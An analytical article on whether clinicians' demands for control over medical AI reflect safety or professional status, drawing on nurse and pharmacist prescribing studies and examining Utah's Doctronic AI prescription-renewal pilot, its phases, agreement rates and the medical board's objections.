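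Muting repeat alerts, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff, worsened the model's performance at Tufts. An early false alert could silence a later correct one. When the researchers used only the peak score from each stay, the model performed about as well at Tufts as at the four health systems. When they used scores from throughout the stay, its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window at the four systems. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, which may partly explain the difference. A hospital would need to test the model together with its muting rule to know what staff will experience.

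### The Stanford interviews

The sepsis model only gave advice, and people who build and use newer systems say those rarely act alone either. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinical users in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One called the systems "0% autonomous". Another described software that helps program deep brain stimulators, which are implants that send electrical pulses to the brain. The software cuts the clinician's work from 15 minutes to five, but a clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

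The researchers concluded that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. This matches what participants said about diagnosis, but it is too broad if the conclusion also covers software that adjusts insulin doses.

Participants gave safety, regulation and liability as reasons for the oversight. One warned that leaving out a drug's milligram amount would be immediately dangerous. Another said that surgeons may distrust a tool because they are "on the hook" for the result. A doctoral student in biomedical data science also brought up status, describing a fear that AI would replace doctors and saying that clinicians were moving into a role closer to "chaperoning" the software.

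Some technical objections had little to do with who gets the blame. A professor of medicine who is also a chief data scientist had asked a system of several AI agents which clinical trials a patient could join. "Sometimes it says four trials, sometimes zero," he said. He also thought the field did not yet know which performance measures matter. The doctoral student thought verifying the output was a bigger bottleneck than generating it.

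These were mostly people with technical backgrounds at universities, technology companies and research institutions. Clinicians with little experience of AI were underrepresented, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work.

### When AI does the analysis

*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* looked at a more modest use of AI. Sixteen professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling reviewed a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep and blood pressure, using AI summaries and a chatbot that could draw charts. One participant trusted AI "a lot" with descriptive statistics but would probably not ask it for correlations. Others wanted correlations, such as whether blood pressure was worse in weeks with less exercise.

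Caution about correlations is reasonable because calculating them involves more choices than calculating averages, such as how to handle missing readings or a change of medication. The researchers found that the chatbot's averages differed from the true values by a mean of 2.7%, but they did not report a similar check of its correlations. The professionals' checking was uneven. One noticed that a summary had put a patient's blood pressure in the wrong category, while another would consider no longer reviewing the raw data.

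AI agents can now carry out a whole analysis, which leaves many more of these choices to software. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a dataset and a hypothesis, then chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical method to use. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind by Bertran and colleagues, in which the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts. Changing the language model or its assigned persona shifted the results, even among analyses with sound methods.

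An AI reviewer in those experiments passed 86% of the reports. Two sound analyses can disagree, so checking each report for mistakes would not settle which conclusion to believe. A standard checklist of analytic choices would not settle it either, because about a third of the 1,120 items the researchers recovered from the agents' work fell outside their checklist, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

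An agent's prior beliefs can also affect its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing beliefs and then had them analyse the same data in four fields, including public health and biology. The agents often reached opposing conclusions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, although it tested only one task on one dataset.

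Repeated runs may still miss some approaches. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents with human teams on a social science question. It found 32 analytic decisions that appeared in the human teams' work but never in either agent's. If agents all miss the same options, their results can agree even when they have overlooked an approach that a person would have tried.

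These experiments mostly measure disagreement rather than error rates, because the questions had no agreed answer to score against. Bertran and colleagues also used another AI as the reviewer. The results therefore do not show how often agents get a clinical analysis wrong, or how many of those errors a human check would remove.

### Different reasons for keeping control

The main argument for keeping data scientists in control is that another analyst should be able to repeat the work, see which decisions affected the answer and try alternatives. Clinicians worry about errors too, but in surveys they also stress liability, and the law reserves certain acts for them. New York's definition of medical practice does not list analysing data. Data scientists who hand an analysis to AI may lose work or standing, but they don't give up a comparable legal privilege.

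There is little evidence about what data scientists themselves want. Only three of the 20 people in the Stanford study had data science in their job titles, and two of those were students. The participants in the cardiac study were health professionals, and the experiments with agents tested software, not people's opinions. None of this research is comparable to the survey of 136 prescribers, so it cannot show how many data scientists would refuse to let AI analyse clinical data alone, or how much concern for their jobs would influence them.

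Data scientists' technical objections may be easier to meet than clinicians' objections about liability. A hospital could require an AI agent to record every analytic choice, repeat the analysis with different methods and pass a test on local patients before anyone uses the result. Those steps could expose many hidden choices without a data scientist approving each output, but they would not change who is liable when a patient is harmed.

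## Safety or status: the earlier dispute over nurse and pharmacist prescribing

Doctors' organisations were defending the right to prescribe long before software could draft a prescription. In the United States, nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training in diagnosis and treatment, began taking over some of doctors' work in the 1960s. Pharmacists have since gained prescribing rights in several countries. These organisations opposed much of this on grounds of patient safety. Researchers have since compared the results for patients many times, so it is possible to check how far the safety claim was right.

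### Theories of professional status

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist, described medicine in the 1970s as professional dominance. Doctors controlled their own work and directed the work of nurses, pharmacists and technicians, who could not direct them in return. Such control can pay well, and Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, cite Freidson in asking whether a profession's high pay reflects better work or "rents", meaning extra income from restricted supply or privileged arrangements. But Freidson also thought professionalism was worth protecting as a way of organising work around good service and professional judgement, an account that Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) draw on in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*.

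The American sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do a certain kind of work. A profession has to persuade lawmakers, employers and the public that its knowledge suits the problem. The contest can end in a compromise where one group works under the other's supervision or only gives advice. The demand that AI stay in a "supportive role" would be such a compromise. On Abbott's theory, a profession will nearly always argue that it does the work better or more safely, whatever its motives.

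Schulz and Harrison, who compared doctors in Germany, Britain and the United States in 1986, divided physician autonomy into seven parts, listed in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025). Three are social and economic: choice of specialty and place of work, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of tasks. Four are clinical: choice of which patients to accept, control over diagnosis and treatment, control over who evaluates the care, and control over other professionals.

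Final authority over an AI's prescription is mainly a matter of diagnosis and treatment. It could also affect doctors' earnings, if the software does work they bill for, and their control over other professionals, if a nurse with good software no longer needs a doctor's approval.

### What physicians say about AI and autonomy

Researchers have hardly studied the economic parts of this model in connection with AI. Grosser and colleagues found only seven qualitative studies of AI and physician autonomy published before November 2023. None covered earnings, so they can't show whether money matters to physicians who resist AI. Participants in three of them agreed that physicians should remain the final authority. In one, medical students and professionals expected AI to cost physicians status and prestige. Radiologists in another thought they might gain prestige by mastering the technology, but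 also saw a risk of losing authority to other clinicians. Only one of the seven studies deliberately recruited people who had used medical AI.

A later study asked about income directly. Grosser (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis. All seven thought physicians should remain the decision-makers, but most expected no loss of clinical autonomy and no meaningful effect on their income. If their accounts of themselves were accurate, income doesn't explain their position. But seven hospital physicians don't represent doctors who earn a fee for each visit, and the interviews were a test of the interview questions.

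Lamberts and colleagues interviewed 20 Dutch hospital physicians about craftsmanship, which the participants described as a commitment to the best possible care through judgement, empathy and an understanding of the patient's situation. The physicians thought AI could save time and support learning, but they most often saw it as a constraint on autonomy. They accepted it for standardised decisions but worried that hospitals would come to treat its recommendations as the norm and leave less room to depart from them when a patient didn't fit the protocol. They called a human in the loop a core condition of using AI.

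These physicians see autonomy as part of how they keep patients safe, so the two motives are even harder to separate in an interview. Most of them also used little AI in routine care. The nurse and pharmacist studies are more useful here because they measured what happened to patients.

### Nurses and doctors in primary care

In January 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues at Columbia University published a trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to either nurse practitioners or physicians for primary care. The patients had come to an emergency room or urgent care centre in New York. According to the trade magazine *Medical Economics*, the nurse practitioners worked in an independent practice, could prescribe and had the same productivity requirements as the physicians.

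The family physicians' journal FPM reported in its *Monitor* (2000) that after six months there were no significant differences in patients' health or use of services. Among patients with high blood pressure, those treated by nurse practitioners had lower diastolic pressure (the second number in a reading) than those treated by physicians. Lenz, Mundinger and colleagues followed 406 of the adults for two years and again found no differences in health (*Primary care outcomes in patients treated by nurse practitioners or physicians*, 2004).

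California Healthline reported that the AMA criticised the trial's "narrow population". Most participants were healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women. In an editorial published with the trial, the internist Harold Sox wrote that six months was too short. He also wanted to know how well nurse practitioners made diagnoses and cared for patients with several complex problems.

These were fair objections. The trial was also smaller than its patient numbers suggest. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care to doctors* records that seven nurse practitioners treated the 806 patients in their group and 17 doctors treated the other 510. The results are evidence against the claim that independent nurse prescribing is plainly unsafe for ordinary chronic illness, but they can't rule out a small increase in rare, serious harms.

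*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials, including Mundinger's, for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Nurse-led care probably produced similar or better health outcomes, with slightly better blood pressure and slightly higher patient satisfaction. Consultations with nurses were probably longer. In the eight trials that reported deaths, an estimated 4.8 per 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 per 1,000 under doctors' care, but the difference could have been due to chance.

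In many of the trials, nurses could ask a doctor for advice. The review therefore supports letting nurses make most decisions in primary care, with a doctor available for the rest, more strongly than it supports removing the doctor altogether.

The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes outcomes similar when primary care provided by NPs, PAs, or physicians* (2018) describes a much larger study that also found no significant differences. It covered 368,481 veterans with diabetes whose primary care came from physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The researchers used existing health records and did not assign patients at random. If sicker patients tended to see physicians, the results would make care from nurse practitioners and physician assistants look better than it was.

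### Prescribing by nurses and pharmacists

A second Cochrane review, *Prescribing roles for health professionals other than doctors*, covers 46 studies with 37,337 participants. Of these studies, 26 were on nurses and 20 on pharmacists. After a year, systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading) was on average 5.3 points lower among their patients than among doctors' patients. Blood sugar control and cholesterol were also better. The reviewers concluded that nurses and pharmacists with suitable training and support achieved results comparable to doctors'.

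Blood pressure and cholesterol are only indirect signs of how patients will fare. In most of the studies that recorded drug use, the nurses and pharmacists prescribed more drugs and raised doses more often. This could account for the better readings, but it could also cause more side effects. The review found little difference in adverse events, but the certainty of this finding was low because many studies reported them poorly. The evidence is weakest on the harms that doctors' organisations warned about. Prescribing was only one part of most of these programmes, and doctors were often available to help.

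Newer reviews disagree about pharmacist prescribing. Ireland's Health Research Board reviewed 52 studies for policy-makers in *Effectiveness, safety, and cost-effectiveness of pharmacist prescribing* (2025) and found that pharmacists' results were equal to or better than those of other prescribers. Australia's college of general practitioners commissioned *Community pharmacist prescribing outcomes in Australia and beyond* (2026) from Raghunandan, Natsky and colleagues at the University of Sydney. It found better access to medicines but weak evidence on effectiveness and safety, according to The Medical Republic's *‘Substantial uncertainties’ over pharmacy prescribing* (2026). The college's president concluded that "the evidence just isn't there".

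The Irish and Australian reviews could both be right, because the Irish one covered hospitals and clinics as well as community pharmacies, while the Australian one covered only community pharmacies. A pharmacist in a clinic can read the patient's record and speak to a doctor on site. Weak evidence of safety is also different from evidence of harm, and it supports a cautious trial about as well as it supports a ban.

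### Emergency departments for US veterans

The strongest evidence for the doctors' side comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision from December 2016. Chan and Chen analysed 1.1 million visits to 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians in 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

Of the nurse practitioners' patients, 0.8% had a preventable hospitalisation within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients, but departments tended to give nurse practitioners younger and healthier patients. To account for this, Chan and Chen compared patients who arrived at the same department at similar times but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty, but they should have been equally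 sick on average because departments usually set their rotas months ahead.

The comparison then reversed. Treatment by a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11%, raised its cost by 7% and increased preventable hospitalisations by 20%. Such hospitalisations are uncommon, so the increase amounts to roughly two or three more per 1,000 visits. The effect on deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 1.1 more.

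The gaps in length of stay, cost and hospital admission were smaller for patients with fewer other illnesses and less severe conditions. Some gaps were also smaller among clinicians who had seen more patients. These findings fit the primary care trials reasonably well and support Sox's concern about complex cases. The safety claim is much stronger for unsupervised emergency care than for a blood-pressure clinic.

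Chan and Chen do not think the earlier studies settle the matter for primary care. They criticise the old trials as small and short, and say many larger studies did not account for differences between patients. They cite a notable exception, Currie and Zhang's *Doing More with Less* (2025), which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians in veterans' primary care. Most of the clinicians in that study worked under physicians' supervision, so it can't show what happens without supervision.

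### Five tests for a safety argument

Five questions help to tell whether someone who demands control is mainly protecting patients or a profession.

| Question | If safety is the reason | If status is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the demand vary with risk? | Control is looser where mistakes are rare or mild | Control is as strict for a routine refill as for a dangerous new drug |
| Does it move with evidence? | Good results for patients relax the demand | A new objection replaces each one that the evidence answers |
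| Is it applied equally to other humans? | Doctors who make as many errors face the same checks | Doctors are exempt because they are doctors |
| Would another competent overseer be accepted? | Anyone who reliably catches the errors may do the checking | Only a member of the profession may do it |
| Who gains income or power? | The demand survives when it costs the people who make it | The demand follows their income or rank |

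Individual clinicians distinguish between high and low risk somewhat more than their organisations do. The Dutch physicians accepted AI for standardised decisions, and US prescribers were a little more willing to let it refill low-risk drugs. The AMA makes less of such distinctions in its campaign against "scope creep", its term for letting other professions do physicians' work. O'Reilly's article for the AMA, *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, uses Chan and Chen's results to support the campaign, but leaves out that the gap was smaller in simpler cases and that the study found no significant effect on deaths.

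Sox named the results that were missing in 2000, as someone with a real concern about safety would. The AMA's motives are harder to judge, because it still opposes these laws after many favourable studies of primary care, although the emergency department results strengthen its case. O'Reilly praises the emergency department study for its causal method and for testing nurse practitioners who worked without supervision. Mundinger's trial also tested unsupervised nurse practitioners, and it used random assignment, which is a more direct way to establish cause.

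The American Association of Nurse Practitioners selects its evidence too, and its *Quality of Nurse Practitioner Practice* lists studies that favour its members. O'Reilly also contrasts physicians' 10,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training with nurse practitioners' 500 to 720. That gap is a reason to expect worse care from nurse practitioners, but it can't replace measuring the care. An AI has no clinical training hours, so if hours were decisive, no patient outcomes could justify letting it prescribe.

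The demand for supervision is hardest to justify when nurse practitioners are compared with individual physicians. Chan and Chen found that productivity, which reflects both spending and patients' health, varied much more within each profession than between the two averages. In a randomly chosen pair of one nurse practitioner and one physician, the nurse practitioner is more productive 38% of the time. A policy based only on performance would supervise the weakest members of both professions. In practice, a clinician's profession predicted pay and the difficulty of assigned cases far better than the clinician's own results did. An innocent explanation is that hospitals can check a licence in minutes but need a great many cases to measure one doctor's performance.

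Professional bodies disagree about whether the person overseeing clinical AI must be a physician. The World Medical Association wants a physician to review every output, while the alliance that also represents nurses and pharmacists asks for oversight by "licensed professionals". The prescribing studies give some reason to think that a trained pharmacist could check an AI's renewals of blood-pressure tablets as well as a doctor could. However, they tested how pharmacists manage patients, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. A doctors' organisation concerned only with safety should welcome a study that directly compares how well doctors and pharmacists catch those mistakes.

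**Income and power.** Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, so hospitals have a financial reason to substitute one for the other. According to O'Reilly, the AMA's partnership to oppose this has awarded $5.7 million in grants, and the AMA has now committed $1 million a year to the partnership. Nurses have a stake too, since Chan and Chen cite several studies that found that laws on nurse practitioners' independence affect their earnings. Pharmacists who gain prescribing rights and companies that sell autonomous AI also have their own interests. By this test, nearly everyone's claims in this dispute need independent evidence.

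### Replies to the tests

Doctors can answer that their power protects patients from other powerful groups. One of the German physicians told Grosser that health insurers "would likely advocate for listening to AI", and that hospital administrators always try to avoid losses. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a small UK survey of patients, health professionals and others. Some respondents noted that clinicians can ignore AI now but expected them to lose that freedom. Patients benefit when a doctor has the power to refuse a cheap but unsuitable treatment.

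This is a good argument for giving someone close to the patient the right to refuse, but a weaker one for giving that right only to physicians, because a pharmacist or nurse practitioner with legal protection could also refuse. Doctors also have financial interests, and some of Smith and Ives' respondents wanted limits on professional autonomy.

A self-interested argument can also be correct. The AMA had an obvious interest in finding that nurse practitioners did worse in emergency departments, and on average they did. Chan and Chen also cite two studies of midwifery in the early twentieth century, when it was largely unregulated. Licensing reduced deaths of mothers and infants, though it may also have benefited the midwives who obtained a licence.

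The comparison between AI and nurses is also imperfect. Nurses and pharmacists hold licences, answer to regulators and can lose their right to practise. In the UK, they may prescribe only after accredited university training and only for conditions within their competence, as The Pharmaceutical Journal notes. They can examine a patient, and they can recognise when a case is beyond them and call a doctor, as many did in the trials. An AI may fail to refer a case to a doctor because it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The same fault can also affect every patient whose prescription the AI handles, whereas a poor human prescriber harms only their own patients.

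The nurse and pharmacist studies show that doctors' organisations overstated the danger of other prescribers in routine primary care but had stronger grounds for concern in emergency departments. The studies can't show that AI prescribing is safe. The distinction between simple and complex cases may not hold for software, which can fail on cases that a person would find easy.

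## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since the winter of 2025–26, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for drugs they already take. Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. Routine refills were the least unpopular kind of AI prescribing among the clinicians surveyed in *The Clinician's Veto*.

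### What the state agreed to

Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state waives certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Under Utah Code, a sandbox agreement can permit a use of AI that existing law might otherwise prevent. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created within the Department of Commerce in 2024, negotiates the terms.

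Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025, and the state published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the first prescription renewals came in December. Under the contract, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, when the AI authorises a renewal within the agreed limits.

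The contract also protects the doctors named as prescribers, who may never see the renewals. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. The contract sorts the permitted drugs into nine classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Some, such as vitamin C, carry little risk, while others, such as the blood thinner apixaban, can do serious harm if given to the wrong patient.

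Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the Department of Commerce. But the study tested advice on new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that suited the patient a year ago still does.

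### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient who has taken lisinopril for three years asks Doctronic for another 90 days' supply. The drug is on the trial's list of eligible medications. The website must first disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI and explain how to complain to the state. The patient then creates an account, proves their identity through an outside company, and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's.

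Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions and of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the records show a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, to check for interactions, and whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests.

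The AI then compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It escalates the case if the answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines or suggest a complication. Otherwise, it approves the renewal, which goes to the patient's pharmacy either at once or after a doctor signs off, depending on the phase of the pilot. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The service costs the patient $4.

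### Three phases, and which one applies

In Phase One, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the renewal goes out at once and a physician reviews it afterwards. The AI becomes autonomous only in Phase Three, when physicians handle the cases it escalates and review a monthly sample of 5–10% of all renewals.

The signed contract sets Phase One at the first 250 patients and Phase Two at the next 1,000. Later accounts describe a much longer Phase One. Deseret News (2026) reported in late April that Doctronic had to complete at least 250 refills in each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, before moving on. The contract lets the office's director amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the difference.

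In January, doctors were reviewing every renewal, but early coverage gave the impression that Phase Three had already begun. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", a reading the state had encouraged by announcing a test of "autonomous AI". About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* confirmed that it was still in Phase One. It remained in Phase One on 6 July, when Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

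Phase One very likely continued into the autumn. By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals, far short of the target of 2,250. Even if all 2,317 requests had counted towards the target, they would have been enough only if they had been spread almost evenly across the nine classes.

### The results so far

In May, Doctronic published results for the trial's first five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians then reviewed the recommendations and agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company has also claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The two rates could both be right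 if they measure different things, such as whether the drug suited the patient and whether the physician approved the renewal exactly as the AI drafted it.

The later data come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and published with the public radio station KUER on 22 October. The physician Azra Bihorac summarises the journalists' report in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

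| Figure | Period | Counted out of | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% recommended for renewal, 28% escalated | First five months | Cases the AI assessed | Doctronic |
| 91% agreement | First five months | The AI's recommendations to renew | Doctronic's physicians |
| 97% agreement | The company's public claim | AI decisions that doctors also judged | Doctronic |
| Fewer than 600 completed by the AI | January to September | 2,317 refill requests | Doctronic, in reports to the state |
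| 13 safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI | January to September | Renewals that physicians reviewed | Physician reviewers, in the data that journalists obtained |

The AI completed at most 26% of the requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of the earlier cases. The two percentages probably have different denominators, because a request may never reach the AI for assessment if the patient gives up at the identity check or asks for a drug that is not on the list.

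In 1,000 cases like those of the first five months, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. Physicians would object to about 65 of them at 91% agreement, roughly three times the 22 or so at 97%. In Phase One, an objection stops the renewal. In Phase Three, all 720 would go out, and a 5–10% sample would include only about three to seven of the 65 disputed ones. The objections show how many decisions would change if physicians stopped reviewing renewals first. They are not a count of the AI's errors, because some of the objections would be wrong.

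Neither rate would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate, so the company and the state have to decide after seeing the AI's results whether it has done well enough.

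In 13 cases, two physicians had concerns about the same renewal, which is stronger evidence of a problem than one doctor's objection. How serious the problem is depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed and when they reviewed them. If they reviewed 600, the rate would be about 2.2%. The check worked if the two physicians objected before the renewals went out, but if they were reviewing renewals that another doctor had already approved, that doctor's check had failed 13 times.

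Doctronic has also sent the state its analyses of cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. In the first months, the company rated the risk to patients in these cases as minor to moderate at most. The state has since begun reviewing the company's figures itself, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

### What so few renewals can show about rare harms

Finding no adverse events is weak evidence of safety when the number of renewals is small. If each renewal has a probability p of seriously harming the patient, the probability of seeing no serious harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at least 5% for any p up to roughly 3/n. For 600 renewals, 3/n is 0.5%, so a record with no serious harm is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 200 renewals.

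A harm that affected one renewal in 10,000 would injure about 100 people in a million renewals. The pilot would need about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case. If each of the nine drug classes had 250 renewals in Phase One and another 1,000 in Phase Two, the total would be 11,250. Finding no such harm in any of them would rule out only rates above about one in 3,750.

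The problem is worse for any single type of drug. A fault in how the AI questions people on blood thinners can show up only in their renewals, and 250 clean renewals in that class are compatible with a harm rate of 1.2%. If 600 renewals were spread evenly across the drugs on the list, each drug would have about three.

This calculation also assumes that someone notices every injury. The contract requires Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so an injury may go unreported if a patient collapses two months later and never tells the company. Physicians also reviewed each renewal in Phase One, so a record with no reported harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together and can't show what would happen once the AI acts alone.

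### What the AI cannot see

Doctronic's AI works from the dispensing record and the patient's answers, whereas a doctor who renews lisinopril at the patient's usual clinic can open the medical record and read the last kidney test. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what the AI can miss with only these sources: laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The AI asks about blood tests, but a patient can truthfully say they had one without knowing that the result was bad.

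Jaiswal and colleagues made this their main safety objection in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. They noted that the public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI can be well calibrated on the information it has and still give a wrong answer with high confidence about a patient whose kidneys are failing.

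Physicians' agreement with the AI may not reveal such errors either. If the reviewing physician has only the same dispensing record and answers as the AI, both will approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. A better test would be to give reviewers each patient's full medical record after the AI has decided, and count how often it leads them to a different decision from the AI's.

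The office replied that ordinary renewals often have the same weakness. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose earlier records they can't see. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The office argued that requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

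The comparison has limits, according to the same memo, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot also treats long-term illness, where past results matter most. The office still recommended only that Doctronic ask patients to link their records or book a free video visit, and note why any declined. It rejected a strict requirement partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service.

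The office also argued that the drug list reduces the danger because it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But as Nonalgorithmic points out, the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests. In its own memo, the office also proposed that patients on apixaban have current laboratory values on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

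### The medical board's letter

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, questioned the office's director, Zach Boyd, at a meeting in March 2026. Eleven of the 14 members then signed a letter, dated 20 April, that strongly recommended suspending the programme at once, "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Associated Press dates the letter to March.

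Part of the letter is about safety. The board wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and interactions. Without this review, it warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press. He said patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

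The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in its letter called the lack of consultation "a major concern". It also described overseeing refills as a task reserved for licensed practitioners. Three of the 11 signatories were physician assistants, so the signatories were not defending the authority of physicians alone.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the programme was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also said that the department had no financial interest in the outcome and described the board's role as advisory. A footnote suggested that the board should have drawn up its letter in a public meeting. The department later told KUER that state law had not required it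 to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

The state's main answer was sound for Phase One, but the board was also worried about the phases after it. Having physicians check every renewal now doesn't show that it will be safe for them to stop. The board also didn't say what evidence would justify ending the suspension it asked for, and it treated reassessment at every refill as normal practice, although the state had reason to think that many refills get only a brief review.

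The complaint about being bypassed had a practical basis. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed screening questions about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner, and regular physician visits for people on long-term prednisone, a steroid. The experts the state consulted before launch had left these drugs on the list without those conditions. If the boards had seen the list first, patients might have had the extra protection from the start.

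Perrone reported that the five AI specialists who oversee the programme include no doctors. The lack of doctors is a reasonable safety objection if nobody else with clinical training can stop the pilot. The objection would be closer to one about status if the board refused to accept pharmacists or outside researchers in that role. The board's letter asked only for "professionals with medical backgrounds".

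Board members also asked whether doctors could keep their own patients out of the pilot. Boyd said they could not, because the service deals directly with consumers. An opt-out would ease doctors' worries about liability, but it would also let them overrule patients who wanted the service. A less restrictive safeguard would be to notify the original prescriber of each renewal, so that the prescriber could warn the patient or arrange a visit.

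Some critics had no professional authority to defend. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also urged Utah to suspend AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that the pilot should stop for a redesign. He thought its methods might injure patients and produce poor data. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors.

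### The case for access

All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. A renewal that costs $4 and takes minutes could keep a patient from running out of a blood-pressure drug. Missing a renewal can harm a patient just as an inappropriate renewal can, so a safety comparison has to include the patients who go without treatment under the present system.

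The office's memo cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their drugs as directed. That figure is a poor guide to how many lives faster renewals could save, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects or price, or because they forget, and AI renewals don't solve those problems.

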